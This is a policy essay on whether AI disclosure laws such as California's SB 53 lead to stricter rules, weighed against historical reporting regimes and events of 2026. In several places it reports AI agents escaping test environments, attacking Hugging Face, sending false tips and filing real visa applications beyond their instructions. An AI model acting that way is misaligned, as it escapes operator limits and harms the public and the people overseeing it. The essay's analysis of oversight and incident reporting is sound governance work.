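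While the reports came in every year, successive administrations fought over limits on power plants. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions of Broader Authority* (2026) traces the dispute. The Obama administration's 2015 rule relied on moving electricity generation to cleaner sources, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that EPA could not require this. The first Trump administration had issued a narrower rule in 2019, which the Biden administration replaced in 2024 with standards based on capturing carbon dioxide from some plants and burning natural gas alongside coal in others. In September 2026 EPA repealed most of the 2024 standards and proposed to repeal the rest.

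More emissions reports would have settled very little of this. Power plants had been reporting their carbon dioxide since the 1990s under an earlier programme, so everyone knew roughly how much they emitted. The dispute was about EPA's legal authority and the cost of cutting emissions. EPA (2026) justified the repeal by arguing that carbon capture was not available at the scale and pace the standards required. The reports were accurate but did not help anyone choose between the policies under discussion.

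Reporting did support one substantive measure. In 2022 Congress created a charge on excess methane from oil and gas facilities, calculated from the emissions they reported. EPA issued the detailed rules in November 2024 but notes that they are no longer in effect because of a congressional resolution. Congress later postponed the charge itself to 2034, before any company had paid it.

In September 2025, EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for 46 source categories, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Certain parts of the oil and gas industry would still have to report, but not until 2034. In February 2026, EPA also withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Without that finding, the agency has no authority to limit greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles, according to its *Rescission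 of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). A government that has given up the power to regulate has less use for the information, which is one reason a reporting law may not last once rules are no longer expected.

By November 2026 EPA had not made a final decision on the reporting proposal. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), the agency had more than 50,000 comments to consider and had lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025. It had postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March to October 2026, and then to 10 March 2027, partly because its reporting software was not ready. Reports on 2026 emissions are due three weeks later. Two environmental groups sued over the second delay on 22 October.

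The programme has thus partly stopped working without a repeal. A legislature that keeps a disclosure law but lets the office that receives the reports run down could lose the information in the same way. When EPA proposed ending the programme, some companies asked it to keep the programme in whole or in part. Senators from both parties urged it to withdraw the proposal because they feared damage to carbon capture investments and energy exports. Colorado, which had depended on EPA's software, built its own forms to keep its state programme running.

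California's own emissions-reporting programme, which regulators updated in September 2026, supports a market in which companies must hold permits for their emissions. But the 2006 state law that required reporting also set a target for cutting emissions, so legislators had already decided to act when they asked for the information.

Like SB 53, the federal programme collected data from large companies while politicians disagreed about whether to limit what those companies did. The case for disclosure is stronger for AI in one respect, because legislators do not yet know how dangerous the models are or how well the safeguards work, and good reports could help to answer both questions. Reports would help less if the argument shifted to the cost of rules or to whether Washington or the states should write them.

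### The ozone layer

In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists had suspected since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were destroying the layer. Countries disagreed about how to limit CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to cut uses such as aerosols, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. The convention therefore required research, monitoring and the exchange of information, including production data, but set no limits on CFCs. The governments agreed to keep negotiating a separate protocol to limit them.

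Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica*. Their instruments at Halley Bay had recorded a fall of roughly 40 percent in springtime ozone over about a decade. In September 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. After scientists linked the Antarctic losses to the chemicals, governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate the main CFCs.

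Although the ozone agreements look like the best example of disclosure first and rules second, the disclosure requirements were not yet in force when countries agreed to the rules. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirty months after adopting the Vienna Convention, but the convention did not take effect until September 1988. The Antarctic ozone measurements came from a British research programme that had begun in the 1950s. Governments did exchange information at workshops in 1986, which helped them to agree, but the convention did not yet legally require it.

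The role of the Antarctic discovery is also uncertain. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that it had little direct influence on the talks because scientists had not yet explained it. It may still have made the public and politicians more willing to accept limits. The cost of those limits also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within several years if regulation made them worthwhile, and it endorsed international limits.

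Like CFC production, frontier AI has few producers, which makes both reporting and agreement easier. However, anyone with the right instrument could measure ozone without DuPont's permission, and no similar instrument exists for measuring the danger of an AI model. Governments also had only one family of chemicals to replace, whereas companies use the same AI model for both dangerous and valuable work. The ozone treaties more clearly support starting with a modest rule, since governments tightened the limits several times after 1987 as evidence accumulated.

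### When disclosure changes behaviour

These cases include some successes, but they provide little evidence of how often disclosure works. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil compared eighteen policies, fifteen American and three international. They began as sceptics but became what they call pragmatists after finding that some policies worked and others were costly failures.

Fung and colleagues concluded that information changes behaviour only when it fits into decisions that people already make. Someone choosing a restaurant can use a hygiene grade in the window, because they see it as they choose and it needs no explanation. If enough customers respond, the owner notices and cleans the kitchen. Fung and colleagues call this chain an action cycle, and it can break at any step. For example, the colour-coded terrorist threat level that the US government published after the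 attacks of September 2001 left people unsure what to do.

The success of even the hygiene grades is less certain than it once seemed. An early study of Los Angeles by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that food-related hospital admissions fell after restaurants had to display grades. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the evidence in 2019 and attributed most of the apparent effect to an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region.

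Fung and colleagues also found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. The ones that grew stronger had organized groups of users, benefited at least some of the companies that disclosed, and contained information that people could understand. SB 53 has some of these supports, since advocacy groups read the system cards and Anthropic backed the law, but advocacy groups cannot use the confidential reports.

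The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that disclosure mandates usually fail because success depends on lawmakers choosing the right information, companies explaining it clearly, and readers finding, understanding and using it, which rarely all happens. Borrowers sign stacks of mortgage documents without reading them, and patients forget much of what their consent forms say. Adding another form makes matters worse because it leaves people with less attention for the others.

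Most of their evidence is about ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a loan or a treatment. Much of the evidence in *Full Disclosure* is also about consumers, though the book covers investors, workers and communities as well. Incident reports under SB 53 go to officials whose job is to read them, so the fact that patients ignore consent forms is weak evidence that a trained analyst would ignore a report that a model had escaped its developer's control.

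Officials can have the same problems, though. Duplicate crash reports confused NHTSA's investigators, and a legislator with no technical training may understand a long system card no better than a borrower understands a mortgage contract. Timing, which Fung and colleagues discuss, may help in California, where the annual summary of AI incidents should at least reach legislators in January, while they are preparing the year's bills.

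### When reporting led to rules

The table compares the five cases. The last column matters because in every case something besides the reports also pushed governments to act or to stop acting.

| Case | What followed | Could outsiders check the information? | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports | Corrected charts and procedures; possibly some support for the 1981 cockpit rule | Sometimes, from radar and flight recorders | Fatal crashes |
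| Automated cars | Investigations and recalls, but no federal driving standard yet | Often, from video, police and victims | Pressure from companies to deploy |
| Toxic releases | Lower reported emissions, and a stronger law on air pollutants in 1990 | Partly, from air monitors | Bhopal, acid rain and a president's promise |
| Greenhouse gases | A methane charge that Congress postponed before anyone paid it | Partly, from fuel and satellite data | Changes of government and lawsuits |
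| Ozone layer | Binding limits in 1987, then a phase-out | Yes, with independent instruments | Substitutes for CFCs, and public alarm |

Reports were most useful when they supplied the missing information that was holding up a decision. Before the toxics inventory, Congress did not know how much toxic pollution factories were releasing into the air, and a single national total was enough to show that the old law had achieved little. By contrast, annual emissions figures could not show whether carbon capture was affordable. Legislators deciding whether to require independent tests of AI need to know how often developers' own tests miss a danger. California's incident reports are unlikely to show this because they need not explain causes.

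It also helped if officials could act without waiting for a new law. NHTSA could open an investigation, demand a video and press for a recall. Bommasani and colleagues similarly suggest that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that reports of AI harm uncover. This is plausible for an AI product that gives bad medical advice, because medical regulators already exist. It is less plausible for a frontier model that escapes during testing, because no Californian agency has a general power to halt its development, so stopping it after a warning would require legislation.

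Outside checks also helped reveal problems in companies' reports. NHTSA learned from video what Cruise had omitted, and air monitors cast doubt on some reported declines in toxic releases. Much of the evidence about frontier AI stays on the developer's computers, where it is harder for outsiders to check.

Rules also came sooner when compliance looked affordable and an event had frightened people. Congress strengthened the air-pollution law within two years of the first toxics figures, and governments limited CFCs within thirty months of the Vienna meeting. Self-driving cars had no comparable disaster, and they still have no driving standard. If AI follows the same path as self-driving cars, much of the harm that a disclosure law is meant to help prevent could happen before substantive rules arrive.

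This evidence is weak. These five systems are well known partly because they lasted or led to something, and nobody has counted the reporting laws that produced only unread forms. With five cases and at least four possible conditions, many explanations fit equally well. None of the cases shows what would have happened in the same industry without reports, so a rule that followed the reports might have come without them.

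Five cases are too few to establish much. On a generous count, reporting contributed to a substantive rule in three of them. Even if the five were a random sample of all reporting systems, which they are not, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The mandate in the earlier example, with imperfect reports, needed legislators to act about 56 percent of the time, and the historical record cannot show whether California will fall above or below that threshold.

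## Does disclosure lead to substantive rules or take their place?

The option argument treats legislators' willingness to act as fixed, whatever law they pass first. Critics of SB 53 think that passing it makes legislators less willing to go further. Once a governor has signed a transparency law, he can tell voters that the state has dealt with dangerous AI, and companies can answer every stricter bill by pointing to their compliance. Defenders expect the opposite because they think a disclosure law trains the officials, settles the definitions and gathers the allies that stricter rules need. California's first year under SB 53 is an imperfect test of both predictions, because that summer's rogue agents also changed the politics of AI.

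### How disclosure can displace stricter rules

California has more than once settled for disclosure when a stricter bill was under consideration. In 2025, the year of SB 53, legislators also considered AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could prove them safe. The state instead enacted SB 243, which makes operators tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind children of it every three hours. In *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, a Georgetown University commentary on SB 53 and SB 243, Bhumika Nebhnani says she thinks a disclosure law becomes a ceiling when nobody changes their behaviour or policy because of it. To prevent this, she wants California's agencies to check developers' risk assessments against independent benchmarks and order more tests where necessary. But SB 53 doesn't let any agency order a test, so legislators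 would have to strengthen the law for it to become the beginning she hopes for.

Companies have reason to prefer disclosure laws. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* points out that disclosure takes up executives' time but, unlike a ban on releasing a model, does not threaten their business. It describes the theory that investors, customers and critics will punish careless companies once they have the facts. A legislator who believes this has no reason to plan a second step. The commentary rejects the theory, partly because financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash. The crash is a poor example of disclosure taking the place of substantive rules, however, since Congress imposed much stricter rules on banks in 2010.

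Some critics say the delay began before SB 53. In June 2025, Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, complained that the expert group Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had barely discussed companies' liability for harm caused by their products. They expected the group's report, which came out more than halfway through the legislative year, to stall liability bills until at least 2026, and feared that legislators would take it as a sign that Newsom would veto such bills again. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a similar shift in California, New York and Michigan, where the main frontier AI bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

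New York is the clearest case of a disclosure law displacing a stricter one. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and stopped developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Hochul then had the text rewritten along the lines of California's SB 53, a milder law with no such prohibition. Without SB 53 to copy, she might have vetoed the bill, leaving New York with neither version, or accepted more of the original.

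Americans for Responsible Innovation worried that Congress would copy California's SB 53. Under that law, a company that discovered a catastrophic risk in a model it had already released would have no general duty to reduce it. A company could also satisfy the law with a framework stating that it does almost nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant. If Congress copied these gaps and also overrode state law, the states could not fill them.

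In *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), the legal scholar David Pozen found that disclosure in other fields had shifted from supporting substantive rules towards replacing them. Early in the twentieth century and again in the 1960s and 1970s, American reformers who demanded disclosure usually wanted a stronger government and were ready to add stricter rules where disclosure failed. They fought for airbags as well as product information. From the 1980s, officials increasingly used disclosure to avoid regulating. In 2017, for instance, the head of the Federal Communications Commission proposed replacing rules against internet providers favouring some traffic with only a requirement that providers describe their practices.

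Campaign finance shows how disclosure can weaken existing rules. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a requirement to disclose large political contributions, praising publicity as a deterrent to corruption. Opponents of spending limits then argued that disclosure worked well enough to make limits unnecessary. Judges increasingly agreed, and in 2010 the Court struck down a ban on some corporate political spending while praising disclosure as the proper alternative. Pozen concludes that disclosure laws helped people who wanted less regulation, without harming the regulators.

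This mechanism depends on free-speech law, under which judges often ask whether a milder measure would do, so it matters most for AI rules that a company can portray as limits on speech, and much less for rules about securing model weights. Another of Pozen's examples may be closer to AI. In 2000, two federal departments found that written disclosures on home loans did little for poor borrowers and sometimes protected dishonest lenders, who could point to the signed forms. An AI developer sued after a disaster might point to its published framework in the same way. Pozen also accepts that some disclosure works, and cites the Toxics Release Inventory.

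### How disclosure can prepare for stricter rules

Some people who dislike early regulation still defend disclosure as a first step. John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute in October 2026, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Rinehart had argued for the same institute a year earlier that states should wait, so Bailey's position suggests that some opponents of early regulation have come to accept disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the hope that disclosure will create the "information infrastructure" for later policy. Winter and Bullock likewise expect officials to get better at handling secret technical reports by receiving some.

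A disclosure law also gives later rules something to build on. An auditor cannot check whether a company follows its safety plan unless the company has written one, and a legislature that wants more incident reports can add to an existing list. A California Assembly committee's analysis of a bill on independent verifiers listed SB 53 among the existing laws the bill would join. States can also copy each other's definitions, as New York and Illinois did. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar laws.

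The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard among California, New York and Illinois wherever their customers are. If so, shared definitions also matter because any of the three states could raise the standard for most of the industry by adding to a law the others already have. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, international and company rules up to June 2026, is more cautious and warns that governments still disagree about definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation.

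The legislators who wrote the three state laws have become a small coalition. On 4 September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly called on AI companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They wrote that the agreement should not replace government action, but that the technology would probably move faster than governments could. The appeal shows how little power their laws gave them, since they had to ask the companies for a voluntary pact.

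Both sides make claims about the probability that legislators act on a warning, which is *e* in the earlier invented example. Suppose that without a mandate, public sources would catch 40 percent of severe cases and legislators would always act. A mandate raises detection to 70 percent, and the other numbers stay the same. The average cost is then 16 with the mandate, compared with 17.6 for waiting without one. But if passing the mandate makes legislators complacent and they act on fewer than about 73 percent of warnings, waiting without it would have been better.

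The same arithmetic can also support the mandate. If legislators without a mandate would act on only half of all warnings, waiting costs 18.8, and the mandate is worthwhile once it raises that share to just over 53 percent. A modest increase or decrease in legislators' willingness to act can therefore determine whether the mandate was a good idea.

### From audits to a lawsuit

Stricter measures followed quickly in 2026. The table lists the main ones, and only Illinois's law imposes a new duty on developers.

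| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Large developers must hire independent auditors from 2028 |
| August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | None |
| September | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 | Sets up a system of verifiers and a register of auditors |
| 18 September | Newsom orders a review of the state's AI safety law | None directly; agencies must propose changes |
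| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Depends on the court |
| 18 November | Newsom's office announces *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | None until legislators act |

KTVU describes Illinois's law as the first in the country to require outside safety auditors. Auditors can compare what a company does with what its framework promises, but Illinois largely follows California in letting the company decide what to promise. The audits should make the disclosures more reliable, but they do not by themselves set how safe a model must be.

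OpenAI had opposed regulation in California in 2024. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development and for mandatory monitoring, Engadget reports. A duty to monitor is a substantive rule, so OpenAI was asking for more than disclosure. This counts against the idea that companies will always treat a disclosure law as the most they can accept. However, OpenAI had announced tighter controls on its agents and more isolated test environments in response to the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A legal duty would have added little to its burden and forced its rivals to do the same.

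The two California laws deal with who checks the companies. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework for audits that *can* assess AI systems, although its headline suggests that audits are now compulsory. The state is creating a supply of auditors before requiring frontier developers to use them. This resembles a disclosure-first approach in one way, because officials will find out whether competent auditors exist before they make anyone depend on them.

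Newsom went further on 18 September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law. He asked how to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, have independent organizations verify the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and ensure that developers can shut down a dangerous model. He also wanted the state to receive reports of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". CalMatters noted that some of these ideas came from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

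Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack that month and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He sued on 16 November, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

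Bonta wants the court to order secure testing and monitoring. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of about 80 alleged incidents once, the penalties would total $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement.

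If Bonta wins such an order, California will have imposed a substantive duty on one company without passing a substantive rule. Other developers will have to guess how far the judge's reasoning applies to them.

California had financial reasons to go easy on the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Newsom and Bonta acted anyway, so they evidently did not think SB 53 was enough.

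### What the November report recommends

The Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The paper proposes state safety standards, independent testing, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, an emergency shutdown power and limits on AI that builds AI. The standards would draw on national and international ones, and the organizations that test models, called verifiers, would need a state licence. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Developers with large systems would also have to show that they can shut those systems down.

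Under the standards, companies would no longer write their own rules. The Governor of California's office says the standards would cover all AI companies, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, based on reporting by the Anadolu Agency, refers to major developers of advanced models. The difference would matter a great deal to a small company that builds products on another company's model.

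The verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would fill one of the largest gaps in SB 53, which gives the state no routine right to see what developers redact. The harder problem is keeping the verifiers independent if the companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters. The report therefore suggests that officials consider assigning verifiers to companies. The state could also revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked expertise.

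The shutdown power would go further than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Under the new proposal, officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

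To use the shutdown power, officials would need much better information than the state receives now. An official with a 15-day-old description of an incident, and no explanation of its cause, could hardly show a judge compelling evidence of an imminent threat. The faster reports and unredacted test results would supply that evidence, so if legislators passed the shutdown power alone, officials might rarely be able to use it.

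Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters lists a liability rule among the recommendations. Stein and Harris have been right on this point so far, since their two years have passed without a California statute making frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm. The report also leaves out job losses, discrimination and harm to children, though its coauthors hope that a system of qualified auditors will eventually make those harms easier to test for as well.

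None of this is binding yet. Legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, said he would move quickly with the Legislature to pass full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert report behind SB 53, welcomed the progress on independent evaluation on the company's behalf. California's experience in 2024 and 2025 showed that a company can welcome a general recommendation and still fight over the text of the bill.

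### What the escalation owed to SB 53

Newsom's office explained the recommendations by pointing to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and to companies' efforts to make AI improve itself. CalMatters also linked the September order to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that AI could kill all humans, and to the Anthropic chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. Almost all of this information became public independently of SB 53.

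Besides the attack on Hugging Face, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes shared code, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian one. Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed such events weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

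Bonta's office obtained the most important new figure. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found. SB 53 had been in force throughout the year, but Bonta complained that the true extent of the company's violations was unknown. He said OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Attorneys general could issue investigative subpoenas long before SB 53, so the state would probably have learned the figure without the law.

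SB 53 does not seem to have supplied the legal claims either. The Vanguard USA lists only the public nuisance and unfair competition claims. SB 53 may still have helped indirectly, because the complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures to argue that its assurances about safe testing were deceptive, and a published framework is an easy place to find such assurances. But OpenAI made many safety promises voluntarily, and the accounts of the suit do not say which of its assurances the law had required.

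The ideas did not come from California's reports either. Legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had also proposed outside audits before SB 53 took effect. Several of the November proposals also go back to SB 1047. Only the limits on AI that builds AI look like a response to newer developments, and the governor's office did not attribute them to anything developers had filed under SB 53.

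Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's audit requirement ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so a scandal about rogue agents cannot explain the decision. Illinois started from definitions and duties that California had already enacted in SB 53, and added a stricter duty. This is the best evidence that disclosure laws can lead to stronger rules, but it shows only that SB 53's text was useful, because whatever California had learned from companies' filings by then was mostly confidential.

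If California had never passed SB 53, the incidents would still have happened and become public, and Newsom would have faced much the same pressure. He might have asked his agencies to revive SB 1047, which legislators had already debated for months. SB 53 made the response easier by giving his order specific things to change, such as the list of reportable incidents, and by letting him strengthen a law he had signed instead of openly reversing his veto of SB 1047. Avoiding that reversal may have saved time, though nobody can say how much.

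The claim that disclosure takes the place of substantive rules is not much stronger in California. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so the disclosure law did not cause the earlier bill to fail. Legislators could have sent him another strict bill in 2025, but he had given them little reason to expect him to sign it. If California lost two years, the veto was mostly to blame. New York is different because its legislators had already passed a stricter bill when the governor insisted on California's approach.

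A quieter year would have better tested whether disclosure makes legislators complacent. California had a proposal in January 2026 for a commission with power to regulate AI companies, and the bills on verifiers were still moving, so the debate had not ended. But the state's leaders took up mandatory standards and emergency powers only after the attacks. This suggests that politicians will act on frightening public events. It provides almost no evidence about whether they would act on a worrying but undramatic pattern in confidential reports, which is what a disclosure law would most often give them.

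### Restrictions without disclosure in Washington

The federal government had no equivalent of SB 53, but it restricted AI models sooner than California did. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a process for the government to examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The White House later said it would keep the criteria secret. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, which stayed unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks, reportedly under pressure from the White House.

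Former White House adviser Dean Ball saw this as licensing under another name. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Only months earlier, a draft presidential order had dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculative, and some officials had considered state transparency laws the greater threat.

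A government can take drastic action without a disclosure law, but in this case federal officials had no public standard for deciding when to stop. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Other companies therefore cannot tell what would satisfy the government next time. California's slower process at least produced proposals that everyone can read and debate. However, disclosure alone would not have solved the federal problem, since Ball's complaint was that officials lacked a standard and the expertise to write one.

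Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on September 29 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes's *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). NPR points out that the agreement is not binding. The companies have therefore accepted the idea of an outside auditor, which Illinois will require by law from 2028, but the accord carries no penalty for failing to use one.

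Under SB 53, California's attorney general could enforce some of the accord's commitments if a company wrote them into its published framework. No company has to do this, but it would be a practical way to find out which signatories intended to keep their commitments.

Congress has considered going further than either the accord or SB 53. The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent assessments, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. De Mooy says it also includes transparency duties and security testing. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident, whereas under SB 53 the Legislature may have to wait for an annual summary.

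Companies are trying to influence the outcome. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law on 2 June, the week its chief executive met congressional leaders. In August the company suggested that the state laws could become the basis of a national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation had feared that Congress would adopt California's law, SB 53, unchanged. The federal drafts so far contain more than SB 53, which is evidence that it has not become a ceiling. But negotiators can remove an audit requirement from a draft as easily as California's legislators removed one from SB 53 in 2025.

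Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December. Wiener, who won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco House seat in November, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation after he takes office.

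## How can a mandate be designed to produce information that changes decisions?

Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, has promised quick legislation on incident reporting, and its wording will largely determine what officials learn. Singer and colleagues, in Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, expect the first choices about SB 53 to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. These include which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The choices are difficult because companies adapt to a reporting duty, and a badly drafted one can lead them to notice less, promise less and write less down.

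### How a badly drawn mandate rewards silence

SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. Suppose the law covered every escape from a test environment. One company reads all its agents' logs and finds thirty escapes a year, while a rival reads a small sample and finds none. The first company must file thirty reports and risks missing the deadline on each, but the rival complies fully without filing any.

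*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but the company would probably have met a deadline that runs from discovery. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. They could evidently find such incidents once they had a reason to look.

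One remedy is to require monitoring, and an easier one is to ask for more dates. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's reporting template has fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when the company detected it. If California asked for the same dates, officials could calculate how long each company takes to notice its own agents' misbehaviour. Companies also need a way to hear from outsiders, because automated monitors would not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

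Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises that ten biologists will spend two weeks trying to get weapons advice out of each new model, and another promises "testing appropriate to the risk". If both cut their testing short to meet a release date, the attorney general can sue the first for up to $1 million but would struggle to prove that the second had broken its promise. SB 53 allows either kind of promise, and OpenAI has already defended a release by citing wording it admitted was ambiguous.

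The state could require each framework to name its tests, the results that would count as dangerous and the person who decides how to respond to those results. Developers would object that detailed promises go out of date within months, and that a company with too many to keep will stop trying new methods. Legislators could also set higher penalties for hiding a broken promise than for reporting one. A developer that skipped a promised test might pay a small fine if it told the state within a week and explained why, but a much larger one if it hid the omission.

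Companies also write less candidly when someone can use the report against them in court. After a failure, a company could report that an engineer warned on 3 May that the network filter was off and that a manager postponed the repair, or it could report only that it "identified and resolved a configuration issue". The first version would help other developers prevent a similar failure, but, as Hoefer points out, it would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which draws on the company's own assurances, gives every developer's lawyers a reason to prefer the second version.

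### Near misses

SB 53 mostly requires incident reports only after someone has been hurt. Federal agencies took a different approach in October 2026, soon after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The company had asked the model to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one on a government website and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications, so the episode almost certainly falls outside SB 53.

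According to Hoefer, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance is voluntary. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends making near-miss reporting mandatory.

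The best argument for collecting near-miss reports is that they can reassure as well as alarm. Hoefer expects the collected reports to show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which frightening test results rarely lead to harm. A law that requires reports only of disasters cannot provide the last kind of evidence.

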